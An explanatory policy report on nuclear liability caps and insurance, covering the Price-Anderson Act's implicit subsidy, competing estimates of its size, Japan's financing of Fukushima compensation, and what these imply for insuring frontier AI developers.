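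The pollution studies that Trout reviews fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes to have increased frequent, minor pollution. Trout expects the worst results from public funds that charge everyone the same rate. The American oil spill fund, for example, is financed mainly by a fixed tax per barrel, so a careless oil company pays the same rate as a careful one. By the same reasoning, the equal levy on American reactors does little to reward a careful owner.

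The framework is useful for comparing designs, but it does not estimate how much harm insurance would prevent. Trout relies mostly on economic theory and calls the article's review of the evidence cursory. According to a disclosure in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk. The company did not fund the article, but it could benefit if lawmakers took up the general idea.

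### What cyber insurers failed to do

Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers regulate their customers less effectively than enthusiasts claim. One of their main reasons, as Trout summarises it, is that when an insurer pays to develop a safety measure, its competitors can copy it without sharing the cost. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialised insurers can do better, so the nuclear industry is partly an exception to their argument.

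The better comparison for AI may be cyber insurance, which covers losses from computer attacks and data breaches. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that more than two decades of it did little to reduce customers' exposure to attacks. They found problems at almost every stage:

- Insurers lacked data, because companies did not have to report most incidents and preferred to keep them secret.
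- Past claims were a poor guide to new attacks. Insurers did not foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and had to double or triple many customers' premiums.
- Insurers judged security mainly by questionnaires, which missed important details such as how a company had set up its encryption. Closer inspection might have driven customers to a competitor.
- Most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, so better security often earned no discount.
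- Insurers did not know which precautions worked best. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the victims used it in court.

The insurance in the earlier example fails because it gives a company no reason to spend $12 million a year on safety if its premium stays the same either way.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well overall. Claims were about 32 percent of premiums in 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. But an insurer can charge enough to make a profit without knowing which customers are careful. Trout's stronger reply is that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a basic precaution, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size rises as the company expands a risky activity.

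Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers. An insurer can count self-driving car crashes, but the victim of a computer attack may never learn that the attacker used AI. Experts also disagree about which precautions make AI systems safe. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments collect incident reports first, which would help insurers as well as regulators.

### What this means for a few large AI developers

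Frontier AI developers, like reactor owners, are few and large, so one insurer could study each of them closely. But their risks look more like those covered by cyber insurance, because the technology changes quickly and criminals may misuse it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that insurers have responded largely by asking to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. It is therefore unclear who would inspect the developers.

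Sharing the cost of a disaster would reduce care less among a few AI developers than it does among reactor owners. If five developers split the cost equally, the one responsible would pay 20 cents of each dollar, compared with about one cent for the owner of one of 95 reactors. The other four would also have more reason to monitor it. But AI developers compete directly, whereas most American utilities in 1979 had their own territories, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons. Trout warns that distrust and competition law could hinder cooperation among developers, which is one argument for a mutual insurer that the government approves in advance.

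Developers also lack a reactor owner's incentive to protect its own plant. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the developer's data centres would be undamaged. The developer might lose customers or face new regulation, but liability would have to provide more of the incentive to protect the public than it does in the nuclear industry.

In 2024 Trout thought AI developers took too little care mainly because they were judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. By 2025 Trout thought competition and overconfidence mattered more at the leading companies. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, premiums alone would not change companies' behavior much, and an insurer would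 need the power to require precautions.

A developer's wealth still matters when choosing a cap. Trout estimated in 2025 that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A claim of that size might have bankrupted some start-ups, though their revenues have since grown greatly. It would not have bankrupted Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Suppose liability for a $1 trillion disaster were capped at $16.3 billion, the current American nuclear figure, and the developer responsible paid all of it. A developer worth $10 billion would lose everything with or without the cap, while one worth $400 billion would keep about 96 percent of its value because of the cap, so the cap would weaken care most at the companies best able to pay.

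## How large the public subsidy is

When an accident does more damage than the industry has to pay for, others bear the rest. Reactor owners do not have to buy insurance for that excess, and economists call the value of this protection an implicit subsidy. The subsidy is not a cash payment, so it does not appear in any budget and has to be estimated.

The usual measure is the average yearly loss above what private parties must pay. Suppose a reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident that does $116 billion of damage, and the industry's liability stops at $16 billion. The accident would leave $100 billion unpaid, so the subsidy is worth $1 million a year. Real accidents could be of any size, so the full calculation adds up the unpaid part of every possible loss, weighted by its probability:

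Subsidy = ∫ (L − C) f(L) dL, from L = C upward

Here L is the damage, C is the cap, and f(L) is the density of losses, which describes how likely damage of each size is in one year. Losses below the cap do not count toward the subsidy, because owners and their insurers pay for them.

The formula gives the same answer whether taxpayers or uncompensated victims end up bearing the unpaid loss.

### Why the largest accidents dominate the answer

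Suppose the cap, C, is $16 billion and each reactor has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that exceeds it. The subsidy depends on how quickly accidents become less likely as they get larger. A common assumption is a Pareto tail, in which each doubling of the damage cuts the probability by the same fraction. Once damage has passed the cap, the chance that it also passes some larger amount x is (C/x)^α, where a lower α means huge accidents are more likely. The damage above the cap in these accidents then averages C/(α − 1).

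If α is 1.2, the average excess is $80 billion and the subsidy is $0.8 million per reactor per year. If α is 1.05, the average excess is $320 billion and the subsidy is $3.2 million, four times as large. Yet the two assumptions are hard to tell apart, because doubling the damage cuts the probability to 44 percent of its previous value in the first case and 48 percent in the second.

Most of the difference comes from accidents that may be impossible. When α is 1.05, damage beyond $1.6 trillion accounts for 79 percent of the subsidy. Setting a maximum on the damage one accident can do brings the two answers much closer together:

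| Most damage an accident can do | Subsidy if α is 1.2 | Subsidy if α is 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $56.8 billion | $0.18 million | $0.20 million |
| $1.6 trillion | $0.48 million | $0.66 million |
| No maximum | $0.8 million | $3.2 million |

The first row uses the highest of the plant owners' estimates described earlier. If α is 1 or less and damage has no maximum, the subsidy is infinite. Only accidents with damage above the cap could show which value of α is right, and the United States has never had one. Every figure in the table would be ten times as high if the chance of exceeding the cap were one in 10,000.

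Even $3.2 million is small compared with a reactor's income. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy would be worth about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Estimates from insurance premiums

The economists Dubin and Rothwell (1990) made the first formal estimate in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*. They reasoned that insurers' prices reflect the chance of an accident. They fitted a log-logistic curve, whose tail is much like a Pareto distribution's, to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the odds of a worst-case loss. From this curve they calculated a subsidy of $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, when the liability cap was $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion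 in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on Dubin and Rothwell's paper, showed that its subsidy estimates were four to ten times too high. Insurers pay the first $160 million of damage even in a $1 billion accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had read the policy as covering only accidents with total damage below $160 million. They therefore attributed the whole premium to small accidents, which made accidents look more frequent than the premium implied. The corrected subsidy was $13.3 million before the change in the cap and $2.3 million after it.

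In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes also report results for a reactor at Darlington in Ontario. Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million, and the operator paid C$125,000 a year to insure the reactor up to that amount. They assumed that 30 percent of the premium covered the insurer's overheads and profit, which left C$87,500 for expected claims. Experts disagreed about the worst accident, so they calculated the subsidy for a range of assumptions:

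| Damage in the worst accident | Yearly subsidy if its odds are 1 in 1,000,000 | Yearly subsidy if its odds are 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | C$0.67 million | C$1.37 million |
| C$10 billion | C$14.74 million | C$16.33 million |
| C$40 billion | C$64.91 million | C$69.58 million |
| C$100 billion | C$164.20 million | C$208.35 million |

Making the C$10 billion accident ten times as likely raises the subsidy by only 11 percent, apparently because the estimate of probability comes almost entirely from the premium. A premium of C$87,500 for C$75 million of cover would pay for one total loss every 857 years. At that rate, a C$10 billion accident would cost an average of C$11.7 million a year, close to the expected damage that Heyes and Liston-Heyes calculated before adding overheads. The experts' odds of one in a million would give only C$10,000 a year.

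The method therefore applies the price of insuring modest losses to catastrophes. The American record suggests that this exaggerates the danger. Heyes and Liston-Heyes put expected claims on the $160 million American policy at $280,000 a year, which equals one full payout about every 570 reactor-years. American reactors had run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years by 2018, which would imply about seven full payouts, but there had been none.

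Premiums also cover more than compensation. According to the draft report by Arceneaux and colleagues, the American pool has spent nearly two and a half times as much on expenses, largely legal, as on losses. It also refunded 70 percent of the premiums owners paid for 2008. A listed premium is therefore a poor estimate of what insurers expect to pay victims.

Heyes came to distrust the method too. In an article for the Cato Institute, Heyes wrote that it assumes someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium to match, and that no such person exists. Heyes did not think the corrected estimate was more accurate than the original, and guessed that the subsidy might be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That guess deserves little weight, since even its lower end, about $39 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, is 17 times the $2.3 million Heyes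 had helped calculate.

People used the estimates anyway, because few others existed. As far as Heyes knew, they were the only two offered in testimony when Congress debated renewing the Act in 2002. In a Canadian court case in the 1990s, an expert witness who had made no estimate for Canada quoted the uncorrected American figure of $22 million.

### Estimates from engineers' odds

Another approach multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage it would do, without using premiums. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) does this in the chapter *Results and Implications of the Analysis*. It takes accident probabilities from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from an Energy Department model of a release near Philadelphia. It counts $5 million for each death and $2.5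 million for each injury.

The analysts put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. Even if they had underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, a fair premium would have raised that cost by about 1 percent.

Their published figures are inconsistent. An accident that does $500 billion of damage three times in every 100 million years costs an average of $15,000 a year. To average $600,000, it would have to happen about 1.2 times every million years, or 40 times as often. The chapter says that one type of fatal accident would occur at most once every million years, so the analysts may have used a rate like that and misprinted the other. Their conclusion that the subsidy is a small part of the cost holds at either rate, provided the engineers' odds are roughly right.

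An average also leaves out how much people dislike catastrophic risks. The family in the earlier example, whose risk of losing its house costs it an average of $20 a year, might be willing to pay $60 a year to remove that risk. CE Delft's *The external costs of nucleair power*, a report by a Dutch consultancy, puts the uninsured risk of a plant at several million euros a year, not counting risk aversion. Including risk aversion could make the cost dozens of times higher.

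The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* explains that the official budget cost of a loan guarantee is generally lower than its market price. Losses tend to come in hard times, when they hurt taxpayers most, and private guarantors charge for that risk. A reactor accident could be large enough to cause a recession even if it didn't happen during one.

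### What it would cost to save up for a disaster

*Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011), published a month after the Fukushima accident, gave a far larger figure. The researchers put the damage from a nuclear disaster at €6,090 billion and calculated a premium of €19.5 billion a year for each plant over 100 years. That would add between €0.139 and €2.36 to the price of a kilowatt-hour. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the study from Versicherungsforen Leipzig, an insurance research company.

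A plant that saved this premium of €19.5 billion every year at 2 percent interest would have €6,090 billion after a century, so the figure matches a plan to save up the entire cost of one disaster. It is not an average loss, because it does not depend on the probability of the disaster. With the one-in-100,000 odds used earlier, the average loss would be €61 million a year, about 320 times less.

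The price seems to depend on how many plants share the fund, since the top figure is 17 times the bottom one and Germany had 17 reactors at the time. At €2.36 per kilowatt-hour, each reactor builds up its own €6,090 billion, while at €0.139 they all contribute to a single fund of that size. The researchers also calculated that having the money ready in ten years would raise the price to between €3.96 and €67.3.

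Günther and colleagues reasonably asked what it would take to have the money ready before a disaster. But opponents of nuclear power cannot treat the answer as the size of the subsidy, because the plant would still own the €6,090 billion if no accident happened in the century.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

| Source | How it gets the figure | Per reactor or plant per year |
|---|---|---|
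| Dubin and Rothwell | Premiums and worst-case odds | $22 million after 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the policy read correctly | $2.3 million after 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, for Canada | The same, with several worst cases | C$0.67 million to C$208 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineers' odds multiplied by damage | $0.6 million |
| CE Delft | Expected uninsured loss | Several million euros, or dozens of times more with risk aversion |
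| Günther and colleagues | Saving the full cost of a disaster | €19.5 billion |

The figures use prices from different years and assume different liability caps, but those differences are minor. The two American estimates for the period after 1988 differ by a factor of ten because of one misreading of an insurance policy. The assumed damage from the worst accident is C$1 billion at the low end of the Canadian table and €6,090 billion in the German calculation. Estimates of the odds of an accident vary just as much, because the odds inferred from an insurance premium, which also covers legal costs, are far higher than those from an engineering study.

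Past accidents provide a rough check. Chernobyl and Fukushima both did more damage than the American industry would have to pay for. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so there has been about one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Arceneaux and colleagues put Fukushima's damage at more than $200 billion, about $184 billion above the American liability cap. At that rate, accidents of Fukushima's size would make the subsidy about $18 million per reactor per year, or 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour.

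Two accidents are too few to estimate the accident rate precisely. By the usual statistical margins, it could be anywhere from one in 83,000 to one in 2,800, which would put the subsidy between about $2 million and $66 million. American reactors may also be safer than those at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Still, $18 million is 30 times the Congressional Budget Office's figure, and preferring the lower figure means relying on engineers' models of accidents that have never happened at these plants.

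Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, argues that the American cap is worth less than its face value because owners pay their retrospective premiums over about six years. At 5 percent interest, with the first payment a year after the accident, the maximum of $158 million per reactor is worth about $132 million on the day of the accident. Reactor closures also raise the subsidy for each remaining reactor, because they lower the cap.

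The subsidy for an American reactor is probably between several hundred thousand and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor sells about $355 million of electricity a year at $45 a megawatt-hour. The subsidy could therefore be too small to affect any decision to build, or large enough to matter to a plant that is barely profitable.

### Whether an unused guarantee is a subsidy

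The industry and its regulator have often said that the Act costs the public almost nothing. Arceneaux and colleagues wrote that it had met its aims "at a negligible cost to the public", because the federal indemnity for large reactors ended in 1982. Senator McClure of Idaho told the Senate in 1985 that the government had "never paid out 1 dime" for liability claims. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that customers pay for Price-Anderson cover in the price of electricity.

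These statements are accurate about cash, but the subsidy is the insurance that reactor owners don't have to buy for damage above the cap. Heyes compares this to a government offering to pay for someone's car insurance, which leaves the driver better off every year, even without a crash. A reactor owner likewise saves the cost of the extra insurance each year. The economist Benjamin Zycher objected in 1992 that an actual subsidy would exist only if an accident exceeded the limit. But insurance has value before any loss occurs, as home insurance does for people whose houses never burn down.

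According to an Energy Department analysis that Heyes quotes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission itself concluded in 1983 that the liability limits were significant enough to count as a subsidy, as the critics argue. Even the draft that calls the cost negligible says that liability limits shift the risk onto others "beyond a certain amount of damage".

The better defence of the Act starts from what would happen without it. Rothwell, who had helped produce the $60 million estimate, argued in 2002 that there had been "no direct subsidy". According to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, Rothwell compared reactor owners with other companies that do hazardous work, which normally buy what insurance they can and go bankrupt if the damage exceeds what they can pay.

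In the earlier example of a $25 billion accident, the Act leaves $8.7 billion unpaid. That is $11.8 billion less than if the company simply went bankrupt, but $8.7 billion more than under a law that makes owners insure against the whole loss. If the company could have paid in full, the cap itself creates the unpaid loss.

Rothwell's comparison shows that the Act can protect the public better than bankruptcy does, but not that nuclear companies pay their full costs, because bankruptcy also lets companies leave part of their risk to others. Bankruptcy also protects coal and wind companies, but they need that protection much less if they cannot cause a $100 billion accident.

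People with similar politics can disagree about the cap. AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published an article calling it misdirection for a senator to ask repeatedly whether the cap is a subsidy. The free-market institute AIER (2026) wants Congress to repeal the Act and leave safety and insurance to private companies.

Heyes also asks why the industry lobbies so hard to keep the Act if the subsidy is trivial. The Congressional Research Service reports that the industry still considers the liability limits a prerequisite for building new American reactors. But companies fear a ruinous loss even when its expected cost is low, so the lobbying is good evidence that owners value the cap and little evidence of its expected cost to everyone else.

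### Charging for the guarantee

In principle, the subsidy would disappear if the government charged each owner the average loss above the cap, plus a fair amount for bearing the risk. American owners still pay an indemnity fee, but it can be as little as $100 a year for a large reactor.

Switzerland has tried to charge a realistic price for its nuclear cover. In a study for the Swiss energy office, *Berechnung der Bundesprämie im Entwurf der Kernenergiehaftpflichtverordnung*, Schmeiser and Gatzert (2009) worked out how to set the state's premium under a new liability law. Private insurers would cover the first 1 billion Swiss francs of damage and the state the next 800 million. The state would also cover some risks that insurers could refuse, such as war, extraordinary natural disasters and part of the damage from terrorism.

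Schmeiser and Gatzert considered fitting a curve, as the American economists had done, but decided that without data the result would only look precise. They recommended assuming that any nuclear accident would use up all the cover, so that the premium is the probability of an accident multiplied by the amount of cover. In one of their examples, insurers charge 2 million francs, after costs, for the first billion, which implies one accident in 500 years. At that rate, the state's layer would be worth 1.6 million francs a year, compared with 8,000 francs at one accident in 100,000 years.

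The Swiss premium leaves most of the subsidy in place because the state's cover stops at 1.8 billion francs. Above that, the owner's liability is unlimited, but nobody charges it for damage beyond what it can pay.

To set a better price, a government could base its fee on the interest rate that investors demand for catastrophe bonds sold by a reactor owner. These bonds pay high interest but lose their value if an accident happens. This would at least give each plant its own price, so the owner of a safer plant could pay less. But investors know no more than insurers do about the chance of a trillion-dollar accident, and they would probably charge extra for their uncertainty.

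If the aim is to support nuclear power, Heyes would rather have the government give the industry cash and make owners responsible for the damage they cause. Similarly, the government could charge the owner of an average plant $2 million a year for the guarantee and give every owner a grant of the same amount. The average owner would be no worse off, but one who halved a plant's risk would keep $1 million if the fee fell in proportion.

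A fee would be fair to victims only if Congress firmly promised in return to pay claims above the cap. Under the present Act, Congress could collect the fee for decades and still decide not to pay those claims. The fee would then be a tax on owners, and victims would bear the same losses as before.

Even a correctly priced fee would not raise enough to pay for a disaster. If owners paid $0.8 million a year for each of 95 reactors, the government would collect $76 million annually and about $3 billion over forty years, before interest. In the example that produced the $0.8 million figure, the average accident above the cap leaves $80 billion unpaid, and the Treasury would have to borrow or raise taxes to cover nearly all of it.

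## What Fukushima showed about paying for damage beyond the insurance

Japan's government has had to borrow on that scale. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. By March 2026 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had paid about ¥11.7 trillion ($78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar) in compensation. The law had required it to hold ¥120 billion of cover, about 1 percent of that sum.

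### Japan's law before the accident

Japan's 1961 Act on Compensation for Nuclear Damage makes the operator alone strictly liable, with no maximum on the amount. Japan was not party to any of the nuclear liability treaties in 2011, but its law generally conformed to them, according to World Nuclear News' *Japan revises nuclear liability laws*. Parliament had doubled the compulsory cover per plant, from ¥60 billion to ¥120 billion, with effect from January 2010, fourteen months before the accident.

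Who provides that cover depends on the cause of the accident, as a diagram published by IRPA, the International Radiation Protection Association, shows:

| Cause | Who is liable | Who provides the first ¥120 billion |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary accident | The operator, without limit | Private insurers |
| An earthquake, tsunami or volcanic eruption | The operator, without limit | The state, under an indemnity contract |
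| An exceptionally grave natural disaster, or insurrection | Nobody | Nobody, but the government must help victims |

If damage exceeds the cover, the Act requires the government to give the operator whatever aid it needs. In 2011 the law did not specify an amount, a source of money or repayment terms.

### Why TEPCO did not get the exemption

TEPCO had an argument for the exemption in the last row because the magnitude 9.0 earthquake was the largest ever recorded in Japan. On May 2, 2011, Chief Cabinet Secretary Yukio Edano rejected the idea before a parliamentary committee. According to Insurance Journal (2011), he said that disasters of that scale had happened before and that people knew another could occur. He also ruled out a cap on what TEPCO would owe.

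Some evidence supported this view. A huge tsunami had struck the same coast in 869 and left sand far inland. In 2008, TEPCO's staff calculated from an official earthquake forecast that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the plant. Managers asked for further study and had not built new defences by 2011. However, the 2011 earthquake was much stronger than any the official forecast had predicted for that part of the coast.

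The government had a financial stake in the decision. If TEPCO had been exempt, victims would have had no claim against anyone, and the government would have faced the whole bill alone. TEPCO could have asked a court to decide, but it needed state money to pay its first claims, which left it in a poor position to fight the state. The Act had gone fifty years without defining "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", so responsibility for trillions of yen depended on how ministers interpreted that phrase seven weeks after the accident.

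### How the state financed TEPCO

In August 2011 Parliament created a public corporation as an intermediary between the state and TEPCO. Its purpose, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), is to help nuclear operators pay compensation promptly and appropriately. In 2014 it also began supervising decommissioning, the long job of dismantling the wrecked plant, and it is now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF).

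The money moves in six steps:

1. The government gives NDF special bonds, which NDF can exchange for cash whenever it needs to.
2. TEPCO estimates what it is about to pay victims and asks NDF for the money.
3. NDF cashes some of its bonds. The government raises the cash by borrowing from financial institutions for one year at a time.
4. NDF passes the cash to TEPCO, and TEPCO pays the victims.
5. Every year all of Japan's nuclear operators pay NDF a general contribution. TEPCO pays a special contribution on top.
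6. NDF hands its yearly profit to the Treasury, which uses it to pay down the loans.

In July 2026 TEPCO (2026) announced its 171st payment request, close to one a month since the scheme began. By then it had received ¥11.55 trillion from NDF and ¥188.9 billion under its indemnity contracts with the state. The indemnity payment exceeded ¥120 billion because the contracts covered two plants, Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour Fukushima Daini. Even this first layer came from the state rather than private insurers because the cause was a tsunami.

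TEPCO has no fixed debt to repay for NDF's payments, although news reports often call them loans. TEPCO's *2025年度決算について* (2026), its results for the year to March 2026, records ¥81.8 billion from NDF as special profit, which nearly offsets ¥82.7 billion of compensation costs. If TEPCO had borrowed the money instead, its debts would soon have exceeded its assets and it would probably have gone bankrupt.

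NDF decides each year how much TEPCO must contribute, subject to a minister's approval and with an eye to what the company can afford. The special contribution was zero for fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed TEPCO into loss, then ¥230 billion, ¥70 billion and ¥40 billion in the next three years. (Japanese fiscal years start in April.)

### One yen, out and back

Suppose a farmer near the plant receives one yen for rice that nobody would buy. A bank lends the yen to the government, the government pays it to NDF in exchange for a bond, NDF gives it to TEPCO, and TEPCO pays the farmer.

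Nuclear companies repay the compensation money through their contributions. For fiscal 2025, the general contributions came to ¥194.6 billion, of which TEPCO owed ¥67.5 billion. TEPCO also made a special contribution of ¥40 billion, which brought its share of the total to 46 percent. The other 54 percent came from companies such as Kansai Electric, which had nothing to do with the accident.

Electricity customers then pay much of those companies' share. Operators may count the general contribution as a cost when they set regulated prices, but TEPCO may not count its special contribution. In 2016 the government also arranged to recover some compensation money through grid charges, which customers of every supplier pay, including people who chose a supplier with no reactors.

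The state also advances money for decontamination and for storing the contaminated soil, and it recovers these sums differently. METI's *東電の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023), a paper by the economy ministry, sets out the plan:

- Nuclear operators' contributions repay the ¥9.2 trillion set aside for people and businesses.
- NDF's profit from selling TEPCO shares is to repay ¥4 trillion for decontamination.
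- The state's own energy budget repays ¥2.2 trillion for storing the soil.

A yen spent on soil storage therefore never really returns. The state lends it through one account and repays it from another.

NDF has not started selling its TEPCO shares. It bought them for ¥1 trillion in 2012 and needs to sell them for an average of ¥1,500 each to make the ¥4 trillion profit. They averaged ¥614.9 in fiscal 2025, which would give a profit of about ¥1 trillion. In TEPCO's latest recovery plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), NDF and TEPCO admit that they see no path to the target yet. They estimate that TEPCO would have to earn about ¥450 billion a year to be worth enough. In fiscal 2025 it lost ¥454 billion, mostly because it recognised new decommissioning costs.

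### What the accident has cost

The official estimate has almost quadrupled since 2011. METI's paper gives its history, in trillions of yen:

| Date of estimate | Compensation | Decontamination and soil storage | Decommissioning | Total | Ceiling on state bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 5.0 | None included | 1.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| December 2013 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| December 2016 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 21.5 | 13.5 |
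| December 2023 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |

The ceiling covers everything except decommissioning, which TEPCO must pay for by building up a reserve at NDF. It is still ¥15.4 trillion.

Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, published newer figures in November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026), TEPCO had paid ¥7.94 trillion to people and businesses by the end of March, and ¥3.74 trillion to the state and local governments for decontamination and storage. TEPCO expects the total to reach ¥13.76 trillion, and the Board expects that estimate to keep rising.

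The compensation already paid is 97 times the ¥120 billion of compulsory cover, and TEPCO estimates that the final sum will be 115 times that cover. The American layers of cover, which total $16.3 billion, would have paid for about a fifth of the compensation so far.

Decommissioning could add much more. In January 2026 NDF and TEPCO put the costs they had already paid or could foresee at about ¥5.4 trillion, and ten months later the Board of Audit's figure was at least ¥5.83 trillion. TEPCO has removed only small samples of the melted fuel, and preparing to remove it on a large scale from one of the three reactors will take 12 to 15 years, so there is a good chance that the final cost will exceed the ¥8 trillion estimated in 2016.

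Some of the newer compensation has little to do with radiation near the plant. In August 2023 TEPCO began releasing treated water into the sea, and China and several other places restricted imports of Japanese seafood. By March 2026 TEPCO had paid about ¥90 billion on some 1,100 claims from businesses that lost sales. An insurer pricing this risk in 2010 would have had to foresee a planned release of water twelve years after an accident and foreign governments' reactions to it.

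### Who bears the interest and the risk

The contributions repay only what the state advanced, and the state pays the interest from general taxes. For years the interest cost almost nothing, because the Bank of Japan held rates at or below zero until March 2024. From fiscal 2011 to fiscal 2025 the state paid ¥50.8 billion in interest.

The ¥7.92 trillion still outstanding costs ¥101.9 billion a year in interest at the average rate for March 2026, 1.287 percent. That is twice what the state paid in the first fifteen years combined, and more than double TEPCO's latest special contribution. The Board calculates that the fund set aside for interest will run out by June 2027 unless the government adds to it.

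If the farmer's yen stays outstanding for 25 years at that rate, it costs taxpayers another ¥0.32. Interest on the present debt would total about ¥1.3 trillion if the debt fell steadily to zero by fiscal 2050, or about ¥2 trillion if that took until fiscal 2065. Neither figure includes further borrowing. An earlier audit, reported in The Asahi Shimbun's *Study*, estimated that taxpayers would pay at most ¥218.2 billion.

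The expected date of full recovery has also become later. In 2013 the Board thought it could take until fiscal 2044 to recover ¥5 trillion, according to The Japan Times' *Taxpayers take note state may need 31 years to recoup ¥5 trillion* (2013). RNA News reports that the latest possible date moved to fiscal 2051 in the 2018 audit and fiscal 2064 in the 2022 audit. The main causes were a higher ceiling and lower payments by TEPCO. VOA notes that TEPCO's required repayments had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion a year by 2022.

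For 2026 the Board worked out four cases. In each one the state recovers ¥15.4 trillion, not counting interest. Subtracting TEPCO's contributions and the profit on its shares gives the amount left for the other operators and the state's energy budget (in trillions of yen):

| Case | Recovery ends | TEPCO's contributions | Profit on shares | Left for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO meets both targets | Fiscal 2050 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
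| Special contribution stays at ¥40 billion | Fiscal 2054 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| Share price stays low | Fiscal 2059 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 7.8 |
| Both stay low | Fiscal 2065 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.7 |

Charging TEPCO less each year delays the recovery and also shifts ¥0.6 trillion of the total from TEPCO to everybody else (compare the first two rows), because the other operators keep contributing for as long as the debt lasts. If TEPCO does badly on both counts, the others pay about ¥2.5 trillion more than planned.

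The state does not write anything off in any of these cases. But the repayment schedule has no deadline, so the state can always extend it to avoid admitting a loss. If the state waits forty years for its money and pays the interest itself, it has not been repaid in full in the usual sense.

### How victims claimed

In 2011, the Dispute Reconciliation Committee for Nuclear Damage Compensation, under the education and science ministry, issued guidelines on which losses TEPCO should pay for. The guidelines covered evacuation costs, lost income, lost property and mental distress, and set standard amounts for some of them. Without standard amounts, more than a million people would have had to prove their losses one by one.

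Most people then claimed directly from TEPCO, which sent out forms and decided what it owed. The company began with provisional payments in spring 2011. Anyone who disagreed with its decision could sue or go to a free dispute resolution centre, where lawyers acting as mediators proposed a settlement.

By April 2025 TEPCO had paid on most of the claims it had received, according to TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025):

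| Type of claim | Claims received | Claims paid | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1,283,000 | 1,129,000 | ¥3.54 trillion |
| Individuals, for voluntary evacuation | 2,056,000 | 1,986,000 | ¥0.45 trillion |
| Companies and the self-employed, with decontamination and other costs | 582,000 | 496,000 | ¥7.41 trillion |

The scheme reached many people quickly for a disaster this large because they did not have to sue. However, these figures are TEPCO's own, and the company counts a claim as paid even if the victim thought the sum far too small. One person may also have made several claims.

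The weak point was that TEPCO both paid the compensation and judged the claims. It had promised to respect the mediators' proposals but did not have to accept them. In 2014 the centre proposed an extra ¥50,000 a month for about 15,000 people from Namie, a town the government had completely evacuated. TEPCO refused repeatedly, because the sum went beyond the guidelines and would have set a precedent for everyone else. By the time the centre gave up in 2018, several hundred of the residents had died.

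The Board of Audit found a smaller example in 2026. TEPCO had cut compensation for 12 seafood claims by a total of ¥433 million because the businesses had received government grants to find new customers. The economy ministry had already told TEPCO that the grants were not meant to make up for losses. TEPCO has since accepted that it should not have deducted them.

### Lines on the map

How much a household received depended heavily on where it had lived. The government ordered an evacuation and restricted living within 20 kilometres of the plant (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019), and later added areas further away where the fallout was heavy. People from these zones could claim for their homes, lost income and years of distress, while those from just outside could claim much less, even if they had left out of fear for their children.

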